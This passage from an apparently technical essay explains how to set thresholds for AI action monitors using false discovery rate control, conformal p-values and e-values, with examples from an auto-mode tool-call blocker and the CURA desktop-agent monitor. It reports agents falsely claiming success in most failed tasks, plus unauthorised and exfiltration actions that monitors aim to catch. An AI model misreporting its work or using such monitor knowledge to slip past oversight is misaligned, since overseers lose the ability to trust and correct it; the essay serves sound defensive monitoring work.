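The harm prevented is harder to estimate because correct blocks are few and differ greatly in what they prevent. But the operator may only need to know whether that harm is above or below the break-even point. If 1 call in 100,000 is misbehaviour, each correct block by auto mode has to prevent enough harm to offset about 480 false ones. If each false block costs a 10-cent retry, the break-even point is about $48, and a rough guess about the harm may be enough to decide. If each false block ended a $50 run, the break-even point would be about $24,000, and the operator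 would need much better evidence about how much harm the correct blocks prevent.

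## Setting a threshold to limit the false discovery rate

An operator who knows how many false flags are acceptable still has to turn that limit into a threshold. The threshold can be set to hold the FPR, the number of flags, or the FDR constant.

### Three possible targets

A threshold with a fixed FPR is the easiest to set because it requires only harmless calls. The operator scores a large sample of these calls and sets the threshold at the score that, say, 1 in 1,000 of them reaches. The number of false flags then stays about the same from day to day, but the FDR rises when misbehaviour becomes rarer.

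A fixed number of flags suits a team with limited time. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 flags a day, so the monitor sends them the top-scoring 1% of a million calls. If 100 of the million are misbehaviour, even a perfect monitor has to fill the other 9,900 places with harmless calls, and at least 99% of the flags are false. In general, if the monitor flags a share f of all calls and f is larger than the base rate,

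FDR ≥ 1 − π/f

With 480 flags, as many as the reviewer in the previous section could read in 40 hours, the minimum FDR falls to 79%. Even a perfect ranking would have this FDR, so a high FDR under a fixed budget isn't evidence that the monitor ranks calls badly. The perfect ranking would put all 100 bad calls among the 480 flags, whereas the reviewer who picked flags at random found about 10.

To keep the FDR fixed, an operator needs a stricter threshold when misbehaviour is rarer. The operator doesn't know the base rate in advance, but a standard statistical procedure can adjust the threshold using the scores alone. This requires first converting each score into a p-value.

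### Turning scores into p-values

Suppose the monitor has scored 999 calls that are known to be harmless, called the calibration set, and four of them score at least as high as a new call. The new call's conformal p-value is (1 + 4)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. With n calibration calls, the formula is

p = (1 + number of calibration calls scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the new call is harmless and comes from the same mix of work as the calibration calls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.5% or less. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that this holds for any scoring method, because only the order of the scores matters. A rating from 1 to 10 works too, but the p-value can't fall below the share of harmless calls that score 10.

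Among a million harmless calls, about 5,000 have a p-value of 0.5% or lower. Reading a p-value of 0.5% as a 0.5% chance that the call is harmless is the base-rate fallacy again.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The 1995 paper in which Benjamini and Hochberg defined the FDR also gave a procedure for keeping it below a chosen limit, q. For a batch of m calls, it works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
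2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the next with 2q/m, and the i-th smallest with i·q/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that call and every call with a smaller p-value.

Here are the five smallest p-values in an invented batch of ten calls, with q at 10%:

| i | p-value | Limit (i × 1%) | Within the limit? | 10 × p-value / i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | Yes | 1% |
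| 2 | 0.8% | 2% | Yes | 4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 3% | No | 12% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 4% | Yes | 9.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 5% | No | 42% |

The other five p-values are all above 30% and exceed their limits. The largest i whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags four calls, including the third, whose p-value exceeded its own limit.

The reason is in the last column. If all ten calls were harmless, a threshold of 3.8% would flag 10 × 3.8% = 0.38 of them on average. In fact it flags four, so the estimated share of false flags is 0.38/4, or 9.5%. The procedure picks the loosest threshold at which this estimate is no higher than q.

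With many calls, the procedure sets nearly the same threshold as the FDR formula, but it doesn't require the base rate as an input. If 100 of a million calls are misbehaviour and the monitor catches 80 of them, then at a q of 10% the procedure sets a threshold that wrongly flags about 1 in 112,000 harmless calls. The formula gave the same rate as the highest tolerable FPR for a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

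The procedure can't improve a weak monitor. Auto mode either blocks a call or doesn't, so every block has the same p-value, about 0.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it blocks about 4,083 of every million calls, and the limit for the 4,083rd p-value is 0.04%. The procedure would therefore cancel every block, including the 83 correct ones. If a false block only forces a retry, cancelling them all could easily do more harm than good.

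Limiting the overall FDR also doesn't limit the FDR for each kind of flag. If a monitor correctly flags 900 trivial violations and wrongly flags 100 calls as sabotage, 10% of its flags are false overall, but so is every sabotage flag. An operator who cares about sabotage needs to run the procedure separately for sabotage.

### How many harmless calls this takes

Suppose a million calls contain one detectable case of misbehaviour. For the procedure to flag only that call at a q of 10%, the call's p-value must be at most 0.1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10 million. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless calibration calls. The operator therefore needs about 10 million calibration calls, and the bad call must score higher than all of them.

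The requirement is lower when there is more to find. If 100 bad calls stand out clearly, the limit for the hundredth p-value is 1 in 100,000, and about 100,000 calibration calls are enough. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give this as a general rule of thumb:

n ≈ m / (q × k)

Here k is the number of detectable cases, counted as 1 if there are none. Their proof does not specify a constant factor in the rule, but the rule worked without one in their simulations. They also prove that if the harmless sample is much smaller than the batch, no procedure using only that sample and the new scores can, in general, both control the FDR and detect nearly as much as one that uses the exact distribution of harmless scores.

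Mary and Roquain apply the method to a search for faint galaxies, with 3.3 million tests and about as many calibration scores. The astronomers could take their calibration scores from the telescope data, but for an AI monitor, someone has to check that the calibration calls are harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an unchecked sample of 10 million ordinary calls would contain about 1,000 bad ones. A new bad call that scored about as high as a typical one of those 1,000 would have a p-value of around 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times too high. Bad calls in the calibration sample therefore make the procedure miss real cases, not raise more false flags.

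A large calibration set can also, by chance, produce a threshold that is too low. Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. With 10 million calibration calls and a required p-value of 1 in 10 million, the single most suspicious call sets the threshold. There is about a 5% chance that the true FPR at that threshold is more than three times the intended one. If so, a million harmless calls would produce at least one false flag more than a quarter of the time, instead of a tenth.

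Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that remain valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. One version of the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value to about 4.6/n, where n is the number of calibration calls, so flagging a single call among a million would take about 46 million calibration calls.

### Days without misbehaviour

When a batch contains no misbehaviour, the false discovery proportion is 100% if the monitor raises any flags and, by Benjamini and Hochberg's convention, 0% if it raises none. The FDR is the expected value of this proportion, so it equals the probability that the monitor raises at least one flag.

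This is useful when misbehaviour is concentrated in a few days. In the earlier example of a company with 99 quiet days and one bad one, a fixed FPR of 0.4% produced 4,000 false flags every quiet day. With q at 10% and each day's calls as one batch, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should raise no flags on about nine in ten quiet days. On the bad day, if the monitor could still catch 8,300 of the 10,000 bad calls at the stricter threshold, it would raise about 9,200 flags, about 900 of them false.

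If a batch contains no misbehaviour, every flag in it is false, however low q is. This matters most when the batches are small. Suppose an operator divides a million calls, 100 of them bad, into 1,000 batches and runs the procedure on each. About 905 batches contain no misbehaviour, and a tenth of those will have at least one false flag. The batches without misbehaviour would produce about 110 false flags, so more than half of all flags would be false even if the monitor caught all 100 bad calls.

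*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) notes that controlling the FDR within separate groups of tests also controls it overall only if the groups are large and each contain at least one real case to find. Small batches of tool calls usually meet neither condition.

### What dependence does to the guarantee

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, and Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a kind of positive dependence. This requires, roughly, that a higher score for one harmless call never makes high scores less likely across the batch as a whole. Formally, let D be any set of possible score combinations for the batch such that raising some of the scores in a member of D always gives another member of D. For each harmless call i, the probability that the batch's scores fall in D, given that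 call i scored x, must not decrease as x increases.

Conformal p-values depend on each other because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence meets Benjamini and Yekutieli's condition, so the procedure still works. But their proof assumes that the harmless calls are independent of each other and of the calibration calls. That assumption fails when a monitor misreads one user's instructions for a whole session. The resulting errors may still meet the condition, since a high score makes other high scores more likely, but we can't assume this for every agent. For example, an agent that becomes more cautious after a refusal could make a low score more likely after a high one.

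For any other form of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli replace q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For a million calls, the sum is about 14.4, so the correction lowers q from 10% to 0.7%. Flagging a single call would take about 144 million calibration calls. Without the correction, the FDR can exceed its limit by a factor of up to about the natural logarithm of m, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the dependence behind a similar worst case as bizarre and rare in practice, so the correction is probably much stricter than most operators need.

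### E-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, avoid the correction by measuring evidence with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the call is harmless. You can think of it as the payout from a $1 bet that the call is misbehaviour, at odds that make no profit on average if the call is harmless. A large e-value is evidence of misbehaviour.

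The e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(q·k), and flags the top k calls. Each false flag adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, and 1/k is at most q/m times the flagged call's e-value. The proportion is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the harmless calls' e-values. That sum is at most m on average, however the calls depend on each other, so the FDR is at most q.

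In the simplest case, the operator fixes a threshold with an FPR of 1 in 100,000 and gives each call above it an e-value of 100,000 and every other call an e-value of zero. For a million calls a day and a q of 10%, e-BH then means acting on the flags only if there are at least 100. This keeps the false discovery rate to at most 10% because the monitor raises at most 10 false flags a day on average, even if they all come from a few sessions. The drawback is that on a day with 80 correct flags and 10 false ones, the operator would act on none of them.

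An operator can also combine evidence about one action over time by multiplying e-values. The product is a valid e-value as long as each new one has an average of at most 1 for a harmless action, given everything that came before. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that e-BH still controls the FDR if the operator uses the results so far to decide when to stop collecting evidence.

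The condition on earlier results matters for retries. A refusal by auto mode has an e-value of 250, which is 1 divided by its FPR. If the errors were independent, three refusals in a row would give 250³, or about 16 million, which is enough to flag one action among a million. But if the monitor refuses half of all harmless retries, each refused retry has an e-value of only 2, and the product is 1,000.

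Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often detect more than e-values when the p-values' assumptions hold. Converting p-values to e-values also loses evidence. A common conversion is κ·p^(κ−1), where the operator chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. Even with the best κ, an e-value of 10 million requires a p-value of about 1 in 550 million.

### Deciding before the call runs

The procedures described so far need the whole batch before they flag anything. This suits offline monitoring but not an action-level monitor, which has to decide whether to block each action before it happens. A procedure run in the evening might flag a deletion from that morning, too late to block it.

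An online procedure decides on each call as it arrives, using only that call and the earlier ones. The proof of e-BH suggests one such rule. The operator gives each position t in the stream a weight w(t) in advance, with weights that add up to at most 1. The monitor blocks call t if its e-value is at least

1 / (q × w(t) × (blocks so far + 1))

This keeps the FDR at or below q, because the number of blocks never decreases. Each block also makes the next one easier, as in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

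The weights are hard to choose. If the operator knows there will be a million calls, equal weights work, and the first block needs an e-value of 10 million. If the stream has no fixed end, the weights have to shrink. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the first block needs an e-value of about 10 million if it comes at the thousandth call and about 10 trillion if it comes at the millionth, so an agent that behaved well for long enough would become almost impossible to block.

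The guarantee also requires valid e-values for every harmless call, including retries after a refusal.

A simpler option is to run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on yesterday's calls and use the resulting threshold today, but this doesn't guarantee the FDR limit if the base rate changes. After the company's bad day, the threshold would be loose enough to produce about 900 flags on the following quiet day, all false. Where false blocks do little harm, it may therefore be more practical to block at a fixed FPR and use FDR control afterwards to choose which blocks a person should read.

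### A guarantee on false alarms instead

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a monitor with a guaranteed limit on its false positive rate. The monitor watches agents that use a desktop computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. They tested it on 361 tasks, of which the agent fully solved 290 and failed 71. The agent claimed success in 64 of the 71 failures, so its own reports were little help in detecting them.

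At each step, CURA combines signals such as the amount of text the agent produces, unexpected changes on the screen and phrases like "going in circles". It adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Kumar and colleagues test candidates on successful runs, starting with the strictest. They stop when they can no longer rule out an FPR above the limit, and keep the last threshold that passed. This gives 95% confidence that the FPR on similar successful runs is within the limit.

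With a limit of 10%, CURA raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs and detected 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. The published rates give these FDRs:

| Limit on the FPR | Measured FPR | Failures detected | FDR in this test (20% of runs fail) | FDR if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 26% | 89% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 39% | 94% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 52% | 96% |

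Usefully, the FPR guarantee doesn't depend on how often or in what way the agent fails, but it does depend on what successful runs look like. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the FPR tripled, so the threshold needed recalibrating. They make no claim about agents that try to avoid detection.

An FDR guarantee would be hard to achieve with so few successful runs. If all 290 served as a calibration set, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/291. In a new batch of 361 runs with q at 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could flag runs only if at least 13 scored higher than every calibration run. That is possible when 71 runs fail, but at a 1% failure rate the batch would contain only about 4 failures.

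### FDR control for AI systems

Other recent monitors have guarantees closer to CURA's. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes several that calibrate a threshold to limit an expected loss. One common method requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold loosens. The share of false flags doesn't meet this requirement because it can rise or fall. In the ten-call example, the estimate fell from 12% to 9.5% as the threshold loosened.

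The closest application of FDR control appears to be to a related problem, in which one model searches for patterns in another's behaviour, such as a tendency to write overlong summaries. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by existing search methods were false. They found that adding e-BH with a limit of 10% brought the FDR down to about that level, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by adjusting to the number of patterns it ends up testing.

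Patterns of behaviour are easier to test than single actions, because a researcher can query the model again and keep multiplying e-values until the evidence is strong enough. An agent makes a particular tool call only once, and it is very hard for a monitor to produce an e-value of 10 million from one call.

### What a monitor's report should include

Since few monitors can guarantee an FDR, readers will usually have to calculate it from published error rates and their own base rate. The table lists what they need, with Anthropic's March 2026 test of auto mode as an example:

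| What to report | Why it matters | Auto mode, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The unit judged and the definition of misbehaviour | The FPR, TPR and base rate must all use the same ones | Tool calls; actions the user did not authorise |
| False positives and the number of harmless units tested | Gives the FPR and its uncertainty | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| How the harmless units were chosen, and from how many sessions | Shows whether the FPR applies elsewhere and how precise it is | Employees' calls; number of sessions not given |
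| Misses and the number of bad units tested, for each kind of misbehaviour | Gives the TPR | 17% of 52 overeager actions; 5.7% of 1,000 exfiltration attempts |
| The base rate behind any precision figure | Lets readers convert precision to their own base rate | No precision given |
| Reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of live flags | Estimates the FDR directly | Not given |

All the error rates should be for the threshold in use, because monitors that rank cases about equally well overall can perform very differently at a given threshold. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, CURA's signals ranked a failed run above a successful one 83% of the time, and counting the agent's output did so 80% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the FPR limited to 20%, CURA detected 56% of failures in runs held out from calibration, while an alarm based on output alone detected 38%.

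For example, if 1 call in 2,000 is misbehaviour, auto mode's likelihood ratio of 208 gives an FDR of about 91%.

Readers can also use a precision figure if the report states its base rate. *PreAct-Bench* reports a precision of 89.2% for one model at a base rate of 8%. Dividing the odds after a flag (89.2 to 10.8) by the odds before it (8 to 92) gives a likelihood ratio of about 95, which the reader can apply to any base rate. This calculation fails when the precision is 100%, as it was for GPT-5.4, so the reader also needs the number of harmless cases tested.
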